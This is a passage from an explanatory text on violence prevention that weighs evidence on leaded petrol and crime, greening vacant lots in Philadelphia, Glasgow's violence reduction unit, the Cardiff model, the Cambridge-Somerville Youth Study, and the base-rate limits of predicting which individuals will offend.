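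## Lead in petrol and derelict land: changing surroundings to reduce violence

Scotland's minimum price worked by making cheap alcohol harder to afford, so heavy drinkers noticed it. Some measures against violence are much less noticeable. Removing lead from petrol may have made a generation of children less likely to commit crimes as adults, and planting grass on derelict land may reduce shootings nearby. Neither measure requires anyone to identify possible offenders, monitor them or persuade them to behave differently.

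### How lead affects the brain

Lead resembles calcium chemically and can take its place in the body. Nerve cells need calcium to release the chemicals that carry signals between them. Lead appears to block the channels through which calcium enters the cell, which disrupts signalling and growth. Young children are most at risk because their brains are still developing, they absorb more lead for their weight than adults, and they put dusty hands in their mouths.

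Higney, Hanley and Moro (2022), in *The Lead-Crime Hypothesis*, describe three ways this damage could cause crime. Lead might make people more aggressive, which would mainly increase violent crime. It might harm their schooling and job prospects, which would make theft more attractive. Or it might weaken self-control, which could increase crime of every kind. According to *The Protean Toxicities of Lead*, Byers and Lord noticed poor impulse control and explosive tempers in lead-poisoned children decades before anyone studied this systematically.

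### Leaded petrol and its removal

In the 1920s American companies began adding a lead compound to petrol to stop engines from knocking. The lead came out of the exhaust as fine particles, which people breathed in and which settled on soil and floors. People who lived near traffic could not avoid it. In Sweden, lead in lake sediments rose by 50% between 1960 and 1970.

Governments removed lead from petrol in stages. Sweden cut the legal limit by 80% between 1973 and 1981 and banned leaded petrol in the mid-1990s. The United States began its phase-out in the 1970s under the Clean Air Act, partly because lead ruins the catalytic converters that clean exhaust fumes. The median lead level in American children's blood fell by 88% between 1976 and 2009. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

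Under Rose's rule, removing an abnormal exposure such as lead in petrol can be presumed safe. But refiners still needed something to stop engines knocking, and one substitute used in America, MTBE, later leaked into groundwater.

### Comparing places

The claim that lead caused the late twentieth-century crime wave began with comparisons over time. The American researcher Rick Nevin matched the amount of lead in petrol with the rate of violent crime about two decades later, when the exposed children had grown up. According to *Childhood Lead Poisoning*, he found that exposure to petrol lead between 1941 and 1986 explained nearly 90% of the variation in American violent crime between 1960 and 1998. Nevin extended the comparison to other countries in *Understanding International Crime Trends* (2007).

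This is weak evidence, despite the impressive figure. Both lead and crime rose once and fell once, and any two trends with that shape will match closely if one is shifted by the right number of years. Higney and colleagues also point out that the rise and fall varied by place, and that total crime in Europe did not follow the American pattern.

Reyes (2007), in *The Impact of Childhood Lead Exposure on Crime*, improved on this by comparing American states, where children's exposure fell at different rates. She estimated an elasticity of about 0.8, meaning that a 10% fall in childhood lead exposure reduces later violent crime by about 8%. Comparing states rules out causes that affected the whole country equally, but the states where lead fell fastest may also have been changing in other ways.

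### Natural experiments

In a natural experiment, an event outside people's control changes the exposure of some and not others, much as a randomised trial would. Feigenbaum and Muller (2016), in *Lead exposure and violent crime in the early twentieth century*, found one in American water supplies. Some cities had lead pipes, and some had acidic water, which dissolves lead. Only cities with both would have had a lot of lead in their drinking water, so the other cities show the separate effects of lead pipes and acidic water, as Brookings' *New evidence that lead exposure increases crime* explains. Twenty years later, homicide rates were much higher in the cities with both, and the Manhattan Institute reports that they were more than twice as high in one version of the analysis.

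The most informative study, *Early lead exposure and outcomes in adulthood* (Grönqvist, Nilsson and Robling, 2017), followed about 800,000 children in Sweden born between 1972 and 1984. It estimated each child's exposure from the lead in moss samples that the Swedish environment agency had collected across the country. Moss has no roots, so it takes its lead only from the air. The phase-out of leaded petrol reduced lead much more in some neighbourhoods than in others, so the researchers could compare children born in the same neighbourhood a few years apart.

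For every extra 10 milligrams of lead per kilogram of moss, the share of children with a criminal conviction by the age of 24 rose by 0.18 percentage points, from an average of 16.4%. The effect was almost entirely among boys. This is an example of Rose's paradox. About 560 children would have to grow up with that much less lead around them to prevent one from being convicted, but if all 800,000 had, about 1,440 fewer would have been convicted.

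The link between lead and violence is less certain. Convictions for violent crime also rose with lead exposure, but once the researchers allowed for other pollution from traffic, the increase was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Swedish children had less lead in their blood than American children even before the phase-out, so these results may understate lead's effect in the United States.

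The researchers also had test results from military enlistment. Among the people tested, lead had no consistent effect on intelligence, but it did affect impulsiveness, emotional stability and conscientiousness. The published version, *Understanding How Low Levels of Early Lead Exposure Affect Children’s Life Trajectories* (2020), concludes that such traits explain a sizeable part of lead's effect on crime. That fits the theory that lead weakens self-control. If it does so slightly in everyone, the normal-curve calculation for blood pressure suggests that the number of extremely impulsive people would increase by the largest proportion.

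Limits on lead, like minimum pricing, applied to everyone but mainly helped a particular group. Below a blood level of about 3 to 5 micrograms per decilitre, further reductions made much less difference. When Sweden sharply tightened its limit on lead in petrol in 1980 and 1981, children in the more polluted neighbourhoods did better as adults, but those in the cleanest neighbourhoods did not.

### Following individuals

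Other researchers have measured lead in children's blood, teeth or bones and tracked who later got into trouble. *The association between lead exposure and crime* (Talayero, Robbins and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 17 such papers and concluded that exposure to lead in the womb or in early childhood probably increases the risk of crime, but that the effects were much smaller than those in comparisons between places.

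Poverty is the main difficulty in measuring lead's effect on violence, because poor children often have more lead in their blood and are also arrested more often for other reasons. In Milwaukee, children whose blood lead had ever reached 20 micrograms per decilitre were 3.5 times as likely to commit gun violence later as those with the lowest levels. Some of that difference may come from their neighbourhoods.

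In Dunedin, New Zealand, rich and poor children had similar lead levels, which helps avoid this problem. Researchers tested 553 of them at age 11 and followed them to age 38. Those with higher levels had somewhat higher odds of a conviction, but the link was barely distinguishable from chance, and there was no clear link with violent offences. In a summary from Duke University (2017), the researchers advised that responses to childhood lead should focus on health rather than crime. In *Poisoned Development*, Sampson and Winter (2018) reported similarly mixed results from Chicago. Among just over 200 children, those with more lead were more antisocial as teenagers, but the police did not arrest them more often.

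Rose's distinction between causes of cases and causes of incidence is a reason not to dismiss lead on this evidence. The average Dunedin child had 11 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, more than three times the level at which American health officials now recommend action. Comparing these children with one another can show whether slightly more lead made things worse, but not how much less crime there would have been if none of them had grown up with leaded petrol.

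### How much of the fall in crime?

Higney and colleagues combined 542 estimates from 24 studies in the first meta-analysis of lead and crime. A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies, so the pooled result will be too high if researchers publish positive findings and leave the others unpublished. This is called publication bias. Small studies are imprecise, so without this bias their estimates should scatter evenly above and below the true effect. In the research on lead, the imprecise studies produced many high estimates and few low ones. All seven tests that Higney and colleagues used pointed to bias.

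The American journalist Kevin Drum objected on his blog, Jabberwocking, that there may be few negative results because lead increases crime. A real effect would raise all the estimates, but it would not by itself make their scatter lopsided. Higney and colleagues accept that differences between the studies, such as the countries and crimes they covered, could partly explain the lopsidedness.

After correcting for the bias, they ran more than a million versions of the analysis with different combinations of study characteristics. The published elasticity, also reported in *Life Unleaded* (Higney, 2023), is 0.09, about a ninth of Reyes's estimate. At that elasticity, an 88% fall in children's blood lead would reduce homicide by about 8%. The American homicide rate fell by 54% between 1989 and 2014, so lead would account for about 15% of the fall, with a published range of 7 to 28%. Reyes's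 elasticity would give a 70% fall, more than the whole decline, although her figure is for all violent crime.

An earlier draft of the meta-analysis was more discouraging: when Higney and colleagues kept only the seven studies with designs like natural experiments, the average partial correlation between lead and crime dropped from 0.16 to 0.01. But a partial correlation measures how closely two things go together after allowing for other factors, not how much one changes the other. In the Swedish study, lead explained almost nothing about which children were convicted, yet its estimated effect across the whole group was more than a thousand convictions.

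Overall, the evidence suggests that lead increased crime and that removing it contributed modestly to the fall in crime. The claim that lead explains most of the fall depends on the weakest kind of study.

### Why lead had to go anyway

Governments could act without settling any of this, because lead does other harm. Sweden began its phase-out to protect health and the environment, long before Nevin published his theory. Lead damages the kidneys, heart, and blood vessels, harms learning, and can kill at high doses. Crawfurd, Todd and colleagues reviewed the research on learning in *How Much Would Reducing Lead Exposure Improve Children’s Learning* and corrected for publication bias. Their estimate implies that halving a child's blood lead would raise test scores by about 0.08 standard deviations. That is a small gain for one child, but about half of all children in low-income countries have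 elevated blood lead levels.

The phase-out of leaded petrol has changed which strategy makes sense. When most lead came from petrol, almost every child was exposed, and only a population strategy could deal with it. The remaining exposure in rich countries comes largely from old paint and pipes, and about 38 million American homes still have lead paint. This exposure is concentrated in fewer children, so finding and helping them now prevents a larger share of the harm. Grönqvist and colleagues cite a study by Billings and Schnepel of 120 children with high blood lead in Charlotte, North Carolina. Help for these families largely reversed the problems with behaviour and schooling that researchers associate with lead.

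### The vacant lots of Philadelphia

Lead takes about 20 years to affect crime. Changes to a street could work within months, and researchers can test them in a randomised trial.

About 15% of the land in American cities is vacant or abandoned. *Citywide cluster randomized trial to restore blighted vacant land* (Branas, South and colleagues, 2018) covered 541 randomly chosen vacant lots in Philadelphia, grouped into 110 clusters. The researchers randomly assigned each cluster to one of three groups. In the first, contractors removed the rubbish, levelled the ground, planted grass and a few trees, and put up a low wooden fence with openings. In the second, they only cleared rubbish and mowed. The third group got nothing until the trial was over. Planting cost about $5 per square metre, and maintenance about 50 cents.

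The lots were deliberately designed without dense bushes, which can hide an attacker and which some earlier studies had linked to more crime. A metre-high fence showed that somebody was looking after the land but did not keep the neighbours out.

The work took place in April and May 2013, and the researchers compared police records for the 18 months before and after. The table gives the estimated fall in gun assaults near treated lots, compared with those near untreated lots.

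| Treatment | All areas, as assigned | Poor areas, as assigned | All areas, adjusted | Poor areas, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planting | 2.7% | 9.1% | 5.8% | 17.4% |
| Planting or clean-up | 4.5% | 10.3% | 12.3% | 29.1% |

The "as assigned" figures compare the groups as the researchers assigned them, even though some treated lots deteriorated during the trial and some untreated ones improved. The adjusted figures estimate what the treatment would have done if every lot had stayed as planned. Both are legitimate, but a city deciding whether to pay for the work should probably rely on the "as assigned" figures, because some of its treated lots will deteriorate too.

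The best-known result, a 29% reduction, is also the largest. Branas and colleagues calculated that it could mean over 350 fewer shootings a year if Philadelphia treated vacant lots across the city. This calculation applies the adjusted result for poor areas to the whole city, and it implies a citywide total of about 1,200 shootings a year. With the 4.5% reduction found across all areas, there would be about 54 fewer shootings a year, and even that assumes every shooting happens near a vacant lot.

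Burglaries also fell, but robberies and drug offences showed no clear change. The researchers interviewed 445 people living near the lots. Around the planted lots, fear of going outside because of crime fell by 58% compared with the untreated areas, and relaxing or socialising outdoors rose by 76%. These estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that violence may have fallen because more neighbours were outside to see what was going on.

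### Did the violence move elsewhere?

People who planned to commit a crime in one place may commit it in another, which criminologists call displacement. This is a particular worry with derelict land, because cleaning up a vacant lot does not change the people who used it.

Members of Branas's team had seen this sort of movement during long periods spent in two small neighbourhoods with open drug markets. When residents chased drug sellers away from their front doors, the sellers walked down the block and set up in front of a vacant lot, where nobody would call the police. The sellers also hid guns in cars parked beside vacant lots, where they could watch them.

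To test for displacement, the researchers compared crime close to the treated lots with crime in a ring around them. If shootings had moved nearby, they should have fallen close to the lots and risen in the ring. The researchers did not find this pattern at any distance they tried. *Effect of Remediating Blighted Vacant Land on Shootings* (2019), which analyses the same trial, covers only shootings that injured or killed somebody. These also fell, with no sign of a rise in adjacent areas.

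That is good evidence against displacement over short distances, but the test could not detect a dispute that moved to the other side of the city. Drug offences did not clearly fall, so the sellers may have carried on much as before, with fewer people getting shot.

### Replications

*Urban Green Space and Its Impact on Human Health* describes an earlier study that compared 4,436 greened lots in Philadelphia with 13,308 others and also found less gun violence. That study did not assign lots at random, so the trial is stronger evidence.

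A second Philadelphia trial, *Effect of Abandoned Housing Interventions on Gun Violence* (2023), covered 258 abandoned houses. Workers fitted new doors and windows to one group of houses and cleared up outside them, only cleared up outside a second group, and left the rest alone. Gun violence rose everywhere during the study, but gun assaults rose about 13% less around the repaired houses than around the untouched ones. Again, there was no sign that violence had moved elsewhere. The difference in shootings was 7%, which could have been chance. The groups were also not perfectly matched at the start.

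Repairs reduced gun assaults in both trials, but the results point to different explanations. In the first trial, clearing rubbish seems to have worked at least as well as planting, since including the cleared lots made the estimated effect larger. In the second, clearing rubbish had no detectable effect. People living near the repaired houses also did not feel safer or spend more time outside, which counts against the idea that watchful neighbours explain the result.

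Researchers in New Orleans ran a third trial between 2018 and 2024, in neighbourhoods with more violent crime than the city average. *Building a Culture of Health Through the Built Environment* describes 194 clusters of properties and a first round of work on 243 lots and 53 buildings. According to Tulane University's *Healthy Neighborhoods Project*, domestic crimes fell by 40% where workers treated both lots and houses, and by 11% where they treated only lots. These are the team's own summary figures, without margins of error, and they do not cover gun violence. The 40% fall is surprising because domestic crimes mostly happen indoors, so the result needs to be tested in another trial.

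Studies without random assignment are less encouraging. In *Cultivating Health*, a survey of 313 teenagers in Baltimore, those who lived near a maintained lot were happier but had no less experience of violence with weapons. *The Impact of Green Space on Violent Crime in Urban Environments* covers 26 studies. Twelve linked more greenery with less violent crime, four found the opposite and ten were inconclusive. Most of the 26 compared places that already differed, and a wooded park differs from a mown lot with a low fence. The randomised trials deserve more weight, and they support a modest reduction in gun assaults, at least in poor parts of Philadelphia.

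Greening vacant land is closer to a high-risk strategy for places than to a population strategy in Rose's sense, since the benefit was greatest in the poorest neighbourhoods and a city could sensibly start there. This avoids labelling any person as dangerous, but it still changes the streets where people live. Almost everyone the Philadelphia team interviewed in the poorer of the two neighbourhoods they observed welcomed the work. Some residents of the other neighbourhood, where developers were moving in and property taxes were rising, were hostile to it.

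## Glasgow's public health approach to violence, and an earlier programme that did harm

Cleaning up a vacant lot changes a place, but most programmes against violence work directly with people, through police officers, teachers, nurses or youth workers. Britain's best-known example is in Glasgow, where the police founded a small unit in 2005 to treat violence as a public health problem. Homicides in the city have since fallen by about two thirds, but it is hard to say how much of that fall the unit caused.

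### Violence as a public health problem

Krug, Dahlberg and colleagues (2002), in *World report on violence and health*, put the case for this approach to governments on behalf of the World Health Organization. HMICFRS's *Public health approach to violence*, a summary by the police inspectorate for England and Wales, divides it into four stages:

1. Count violent incidents and collect information about them.
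2. Look for risk factors that make violence more likely and protective factors that make it less likely.
3. Design measures and test whether they work.
4. Spread the ones that work, and keep checking their effects and costs.

Suppose hospital records show a cluster of stabbings near a few bars after midnight. Researchers might find that the bars all close at the same time and their customers leave onto the same street. The council could then stagger closing times at some bars, compare them with similar bars elsewhere, and extend the change if injuries fell. While a criminal court would ask who was guilty of each stabbing, researchers taking the public health approach ask why there are so many, which is Rose's question about the causes of incidence.

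The third stage is easy to skip, because a measure that targets a well-established risk factor seems certain to work. Boys who do badly at school are more likely to become violent, but tutoring them won't necessarily prevent violence.

The CDC, the US public health agency, describes the aim of the public health approach as the maximum benefit for the largest number of people. Despite this aim, the approach doesn't require a population strategy. According to *Exploring the rise and diversity of health and societal issues*, most public health programmes against violence combine universal measures with targeted ones, and Glasgow's did too.

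### What the Glasgow unit did

Strathclyde Police set up the unit after a year in which Scotland had 137 homicides, 41 of them in Glasgow, according to the Scottish Violence Reduction Unit's *Who are we?* The unit has covered the whole of Scotland since 2006, on a budget that is now about £1 million a year. Its first leaders were John Carnochan, a veteran murder detective, and Karyn McCluskey, a former nurse who ran the force's intelligence analysis. When Scottish parties were competing to promise more police officers, Carnochan asked for 1,000 health visitors instead. (Health visitors are nurses who support families with young children.)

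*The Public Health Approach to Violence Reduction*, by Fraser, Billingham and colleagues, gives the fullest account, from a study with 190 participants in Scotland and England. The table sorts the main measures taken by the unit and its partners by level of prevention. The levels are approximate because violence doesn't have stages as a disease does.

| Measure | Level of prevention | Whom it reached |
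|---|---|---|
| School lessons on knife injuries, given by health workers | Primary | Pupils in general |
| Campaigns and peer education against carrying knives | Primary | Young people in general |
| Arrest of anyone found with a knife | Secondary | People caught carrying one |
| Support workers in emergency departments | Secondary | People injured in violence |
| Meetings with gang members | Secondary and tertiary | Young people with gang ties |
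| Training and jobs | Tertiary | People with convictions |

Much of the early work was tough, ordinary policing. Officers searched more people for knives. In 2005 they solved the murder of a woman on a Glasgow riverside because the killer's DNA was on file from when police had taken him into custody for carrying a knife. The unit used the case to argue that officers should take knife carriers into custody instead of dealing with them on the street. Scotland's chief law officer then told police to do this with everyone they caught with a knife. The unit also worked with a Glasgow newspaper on a series about 2,000 suspected gang members, partly to let them know that the police were watching.

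The best-known project was the Community Initiative to Reduce Violence, which the unit adapted from a programme in Cincinnati. It used focused deterrence, in which the authorities tell known offenders that any more violence will bring a firm response, and offer them help if they stop. In October 2008 the unit brought 85 young people with gang ties, aged 16 to 22, to the first meeting. A sheriff (a Scottish judge) opened it, and a senior police officer warned them of the consequences of further violence. They also heard from a surgeon, a parent and a former gang member, and each got a card with a telephone number for a mentor available day and night. The unit held ten such meetings over two years, and more than 600 people attended.

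A youth worker told Fraser's team that about 70 young people from rival areas sat "eyeballing each other" and jeering at the judge, but went quiet when a mother spoke about losing her son.

The gang project was a high-risk strategy, and the threat of prosecution was part of its design. People who cite Glasgow as proof that prevention can replace policing leave out much of what the unit did. One senior politician complained to the researchers that admirers of the model didn't understand that "we also did the prosecution side".

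### How much of the fall did the unit cause?

The Scottish Government's *Homicide in Scotland 2024-25* compares the five years from April 2005 with the five years from April 2020. The row for the rest of Scotland was calculated by subtracting Glasgow's figures from Scotland's.

| Homicide victims | 2005–10 | 2020–25 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasgow | 142 | 48 | 66% |
| Rest of Scotland | 372 | 219 | 41% |
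| Aged 16 to 24, all of Scotland | 110 | 31 | 72% |

The number of homicide victims in Scotland rose by nine to 56 in 2025–26, according to Scottish Legal News' *Homicide victims in Scotland rise by 19 per cent to 56*. That is still less than half the 121 victims of 2006–07.

If homicides in Glasgow had fallen only as fast as in the rest of the country, the city would have had about 84 in the later period. It had 48, or about seven fewer a year. This difference roughly measures what was special about Glasgow, but it does not isolate the unit's effect. The unit worked across Scotland, so it may have caused some of the fall elsewhere. Glasgow was also changing in other ways. For instance, from 2007 its director of education sharply reduced the number of pupils excluded from school.

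A report to the Scottish Police Authority (2024) says the unit "played a key role" in the reduction, but the timing makes the size of that role doubtful. Fraser and colleagues' figures show that homicide and robbery both peaked in 2002–03, before the unit existed, and that homicide reached its low point in 2014–15. The hospital support service, Navigator, didn't open at Glasgow Royal Infirmary until December 2015, according to UJPLI's *Police Scotland Violence Reduction Unit (SVRU)*. Navigator may have helped since then, but it can't have caused the earlier fall.

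Violence also fell in places without such a unit. London's homicide rate dropped by 48% between 2004 and 2015, before London had a violence reduction unit, while homicides in Glasgow dropped by 60% between 2006 and 2014. In *Demographic and socioeconomic inequalities in the risk of emergency hospital admission*, Long, Fone and colleagues (2016) found that emergency admissions for violence in Wales fell by 38% between 2007–08 and 2013–14, from 69.9 to 43.2 per 100,000 people. Most European countries had some decline in violence in these years. Its causes, which may include the removal of lead from petrol, probably affected Glasgow as well.

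The gang project is one of the few parts of the work that anyone evaluated. Williams and colleagues found in 2014 that participants seemed to carry weapons less, but that their involvement in serious violence had not fallen significantly. The project ran only in the east end of Glasgow, yet recorded violence fell by 30 to 50% in all six of the city's police subdivisions, and at a very similar pace from 2011 to 2015. If the meetings had been the main cause, violence should have fallen more in the east end than elsewhere.

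None of this shows that the unit failed. Its largest effect may have been on how Scottish schools, hospitals and ministers thought about violence, and an effect spread across a country is very hard to measure. The fall was also steepest among the young, the group on which the unit concentrated. But the evidence is not enough to quantify the unit's contribution, and Fraser and colleagues argue that the approach owed its appeal less to evaluation than to the story of a violent city that redeemed itself. One academic they interviewed said that stories drive change and evidence does not.

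The story also had gaps. Recorded common assaults remained high, although a change in police recording may partly explain this. Violence against women seldom featured in the story. In 2025–26, current or former partners killed 10 of Scotland's 15 female homicide victims.

### Cardiff and its comparison cities

There is better evidence for a less dramatic idea from Cardiff. Jonathan Shepherd, a surgeon who repaired facial injuries there, noticed that the police never heard about many of the assaults that brought people to hospital. Under the Cardiff model, receptionists in the emergency department ask injured patients where and when the attack happened and what weapon the attacker used. The hospital removes the names and passes the information to a group that includes the police and the city council. The group uses it to decide where to send patrols, which bars and clubs to inspect and which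 streets to change.

In 2011, Florence, Shepherd and colleagues published a comparison of Cardiff with 14 cities that the Home Office had classed as similar. The table shows monthly rates per 100,000 people before and after the partners began using the data in 2003.

| Measure | Cardiff | Comparison cities |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions for violence | 7 to 5 | 5 to 8 |
| Woundings recorded by police | 54 to 82 | 54 to 114 |
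| Less serious assaults recorded by police | 15 to 20 | 42 to 33 |

After statistical adjustment, admissions in Cardiff were 42% lower than expected from the comparison cities. Recorded woundings were 32% lower than expected, even though they had risen in Cardiff, so anyone looking only at the city's police figures would have concluded that the scheme had failed. The rise in less serious assaults may be a good sign, if officers were arriving before fights turned into woundings.

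The study has weaknesses. It covers a single city that chose to take part, and the scheme's inventor helped to evaluate it. Cardiff also started with more admissions than the other cities, and unusually high rates tend to fall on their own. Still, the comparison is far more informative than anything available for Glasgow. Like the greening of vacant lots, the Cardiff model is a high-risk strategy for places.

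More recently, hospitals in Cardiff and Swansea have tried helping the injured patients themselves. Specialist nurses look for problems such as addiction, mental illness or exploitation and refer patients to other services. Moore, Brophy and colleagues (2026), in *A quasi-experimental effectiveness evaluation of a nurse-led Hospital Violence Intervention Programme*, matched 2,068 patients who accepted this help with 6,196 similar patients at other Welsh hospitals. Those who accepted it made about 5% fewer unplanned emergency visits afterwards. The study counted visits for any reason, so it doesn't show that the patients avoided further violence.

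The effect also varied widely between groups. Visits were 14% lower among women and 12% lower among patients aged 11 to 17, but 19% higher among those aged 31 to 50. Patients whom the nurses referred to other services showed no detectable benefit, which is odd if the programme works through referral. People who accept help may also differ from those who don't in ways that matching on age, sex and neighbourhood cannot capture.

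### Copying Glasgow in England and Wales

Glasgow's approach became well known elsewhere before there was strong evidence that it worked. London tried focused deterrence in 2015 in a pilot called Shield, with an added rule that the authorities would hold a whole gang accountable if one member committed a violent offence. Community organisations opposed this rule as unfair and likely to affect ethnic minorities most. The evaluators found no significant reduction in violence, but the project had so many practical problems that they did not consider it a clear test.

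In 2019 the UK government began funding violence reduction units in the 18 police areas of England and Wales with the most serious violence, and later added two more. The evaluation of their third year, published by the Home Office, found no significant effect on homicides or on hospital admissions for injuries with sharp objects. Two years later, the Home Office's *Violence Reduction Units year ending March 2024 evaluation report* called the main results encouraging, but they were still not statistically significant.

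The final evaluation is more positive. In *Violence Reduction Units year ending March 2025 evaluation report*, Cutmore, Horton and colleagues (2026) used synthetic control, a method that here compared funded areas with a weighted average of places without a unit. They estimate that the funding prevented about 7,140 hospital admissions for violence over nearly six years, or 7.2% of the expected number. Among people aged 24 and under, they estimate that it prevented about 3,750 admissions, or 12%, including 550 for injuries with sharp objects. The results for homicide were inconclusive because there were too few deaths.

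A 7% reduction is believable and worth having, though it is much smaller than the fall in Glasgow that inspired the policy. The estimate cannot separate the units' effect from that of extra police patrols, which the same fund paid for in violent spots in the same areas at the same time. Trials elsewhere have found that such patrols reduce crime on their own. The areas were also chosen because they were the most violent, so a blend of calmer places may not show what would have happened in them without the funding.

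The units also funded more than 300 programmes in 2024–25, which reached over 300,000 young people. Sport and mentoring programmes were among the most common. Participants often reported more trusting relationships and better wellbeing, but most local evaluations lacked a good comparison group. INLOGOV's *What works in violence reduction?* (2026) describes the same problem in Vanguards, a London programme whose evaluators had no control group and a lot of missing data. An experiment that began in Massachusetts in the 1930s is the classic demonstration of how badly participants' reports can mislead when there is no comparison group.

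### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

Richard Cabot, a Boston doctor, believed that a lasting friendship with a sympathetic adult could keep a boy out of trouble. He founded the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study in 1935 to test the idea. *Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022) describes its participants as 506 underprivileged boys, aged 5 to 13, from two cities next to Boston. Staff paired boys of similar age, intelligence, family background and apparent risk of delinquency, then tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair the programme would help. They recruited well-behaved boys as well as difficult ones so that joining would not mark anyone as a troublemaker.

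From 1939 to 1945, counsellors visited the chosen boys about twice a month on average. They tutored many of them, took them to sports events, helped their families with problems and sent some to summer camp. More than 100 boys received medical or psychiatric care. The programme was kind, and its theory was plausible, because boys from poor and troubled homes were more likely to become delinquent.

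The first two follow-ups, in 1948 and 1956, found that the two groups had committed about the same amount of crime. Joan McCord, a criminologist who had worked on the second follow-up, looked for the men again in the 1970s, when most were in their forties. She found records for 494 of the 506, and 347 gave an interview or completed a questionnaire. About two thirds of the men who had been in the programme said it had helped them. Some said that without their counsellor they would have ended up in prison.

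However, she found in the records that about as many men in each group had a criminal conviction. Among those who did, 78% of the men from the programme had committed another crime, compared with 67% of the controls. According to Northeastern University, where researchers now run the study, men from the programme were also significantly more likely to suffer from alcoholism, mental illness, high blood pressure and heart trouble, and to die before 35.

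The men may have been sincerely grateful for the kindness they remembered, but they couldn't know how their lives would have gone without a counsellor. The closest available guide was how each man's matched partner had done, and only the researchers could see that.

### Why might kindness do harm?

McCord suggested several explanations. The boys may have come to depend on their counsellors and then lost that support abruptly when the programme ended. Years of attention may have convinced them that they needed help. The programme may have raised expectations that their later lives did not meet. Or the counsellors, who were mostly middle class, may have taught values that caused conflict in the boys' neighbourhoods.

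She found that boys who had received more help, or whose families had cooperated better, tended to do worse relative to their partners. This makes chance a less likely explanation, because a harmful treatment should do more damage in larger doses.

A later explanation for the harm is the programme's summer camps. Dishion, McCord and Poulin argued in 1999 that bringing troubled boys together lets them impress one another with stories of breaking rules. McCord had compared boys who went to camp more than once with their partners. In pairs where only one boy had a bad outcome, the one who had gone to camp was the one affected about ten times as often as his partner. But the coin toss decided who joined the programme, not who went to camp. Counsellors may have sent boys who were already getting into difficulties, which could explain their worse outcomes. If the 1999 explanation is right, any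 project that gathers young offenders in one room, as Glasgow's did, risks similar harm.

The harm itself may be doubted. McCord compared the groups on many outcomes, and with enough comparisons some differences will appear by chance. She also kept men in the analysis when she could not trace their partners, although with only 12 men missing this is unlikely to have changed much. In the next follow-up, Brandon Welsh of Northeastern University examined whether the gap in mortality had lasted into old age. By 2018, when most of the men had died, his team found no significant difference in death rates between the groups. According to the university's *Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study*, the researchers are now studying whether the programme affected the men's children.

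The evidence that the programme harmed the boys is therefore suggestive, a little like the evidence on deaths from clofibrate. There is much firmer evidence that it failed to prevent crime, since three follow-ups over about 30 years found no reduction. That failure is not a reason to reject mentoring in general, because reviews of more recent trials have found modest benefits on average, and today's programmes differ from Cabot's in many ways.

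They do share his difficulty in knowing whether they work. The evaluation of London's Vanguards had no control group. A similar evaluation of the Massachusetts programme would have found devoted counsellors and grateful men, but it could not have shown that the boys left out by the coin toss had done at least as well.

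## Predicting individuals: shootings in Chicago and suicide risk scores

A programme like the one in Massachusetts spends much of its effort on boys who would never have committed a crime. If somebody could pick out the future offenders, the counsellors could concentrate on them and leave the rest alone. Rose's case for acting on everyone rests partly on the premise that nobody can predict well which individuals will be affected.

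Researchers now have far more data than Rose did and better methods for searching it. They have tried to predict which people in Chicago will be shot and which patients will die by suicide, and both attempts test his premise.

### Base rates and false positives

Sensitivity and specificity describe how accurate a test is. Sensitivity is the share of future cases that the test flags, and specificity is the share of everyone else that it does not flag. False positives are people it flags who would never have become cases. Their number depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the outcome is in the population being tested.

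Suppose a test has a sensitivity and specificity of 99%, and the outcome affects 1 person in 100,000 each year, roughly the rate of homicide in England and Wales. A population of 10 million would have 100 future cases, and the test would flag 99 of them. But it would also flag 1% of the other 9,999,900 people, or about 100,000. That is about 1,010 false positives for each case it correctly flagged.

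The same test does much better when the outcome is more common:

| Base rate | People flagged wrongly for each one flagged rightly | Chance that a flagged person is a future case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,010 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.09 | 92% |

The calculation is quicker with odds. A flag multiplies a person's odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the share of non-cases flagged (here 99% divided by 1%, or 99). Odds of 1 to 99,999 become about 1 to 1,010, while odds of 1 to 9 become 11 to 1. The flag is equally informative in both cases, but a risk of 1 in 100,000 is still small after it rises about a hundredfold. For half the people flagged at that base rate to be true cases, the test could wrongly flag only about 1 in 100,000 non-cases, instead of 1 in 100.

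Large relative improvements can therefore make little practical difference. In *Predictions put into practice*, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) imagine a method that raises the number of future killers found from 1 to 6 in every 100,000 people examined, a 500% improvement. A prevention programme would still have to deal with 100,000 people to reach those six.

Missed cases limit how many cases a high-risk programme can prevent, while false positives affect its cost and what it is fair to do to the people flagged. Sensitivity is s in the break-even rule, the share of all cases that arise in the high-risk group. With a sensitivity of 99%, a high-risk programme could prevent more cases than almost any universal measure, however many false positives there were. Making a friendly phone call to 1,010 people who didn't need one would waste time, but arresting them would do serious harm.

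### How concentrated is violence?

Violence seems well suited to a high-risk strategy because it involves so few people. *Tragic, but not random* (Papachristos, Wildeman and Roberto, 2015) used six years of Chicago police records to build networks of people who had been arrested for the same crime. These networks contained less than 6% of the city's population but 70% of its nonfatal gunshot victims. The rate of shootings inside them was about 12 times the city average, according to figures quoted by PACEs Connection.

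Yet most people in such networks are never shot. A later study, summarised in Neuroscience News' *Gun Violence is a ‘Contagious’ Social Epidemic*, followed a network of 138,163 people arrested in Chicago between 2006 and early 2014. About 7% of them (9,773 people) were shot in those eight years. The researchers attributed 63% of the shootings to social contagion, meaning that violence had spread between people through their connections. If they are right, preventing one shooting may prevent others, and a programme for people at high risk would do more good than its participants' outcomes alone would show. But friends tend to live in the same places and take the same risks, which makes contagion hard to separate from shared danger.

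Conviction records from Sweden show an even sharper concentration. Falk, Wallinius and colleagues (2013), in *The 1 % of the population*, studied almost 2.4 million people born between 1958 and 1980. By the end of 2004, 3.9% had at least one conviction for a violent crime. The 1% of the population with three or more accounted for 63% of all violent crime convictions.

The researchers could identify this 1% of Swedes only by counting their convictions afterwards, so the finding does not mean that watching 1% of the population from birth would have prevented 63% of violent crime. Any rare event looks concentrated in hindsight. For example, 4,244 people were shot in Chicago in the 18 months from April 2018, so less than 0.2% of the population suffered all of the shootings.

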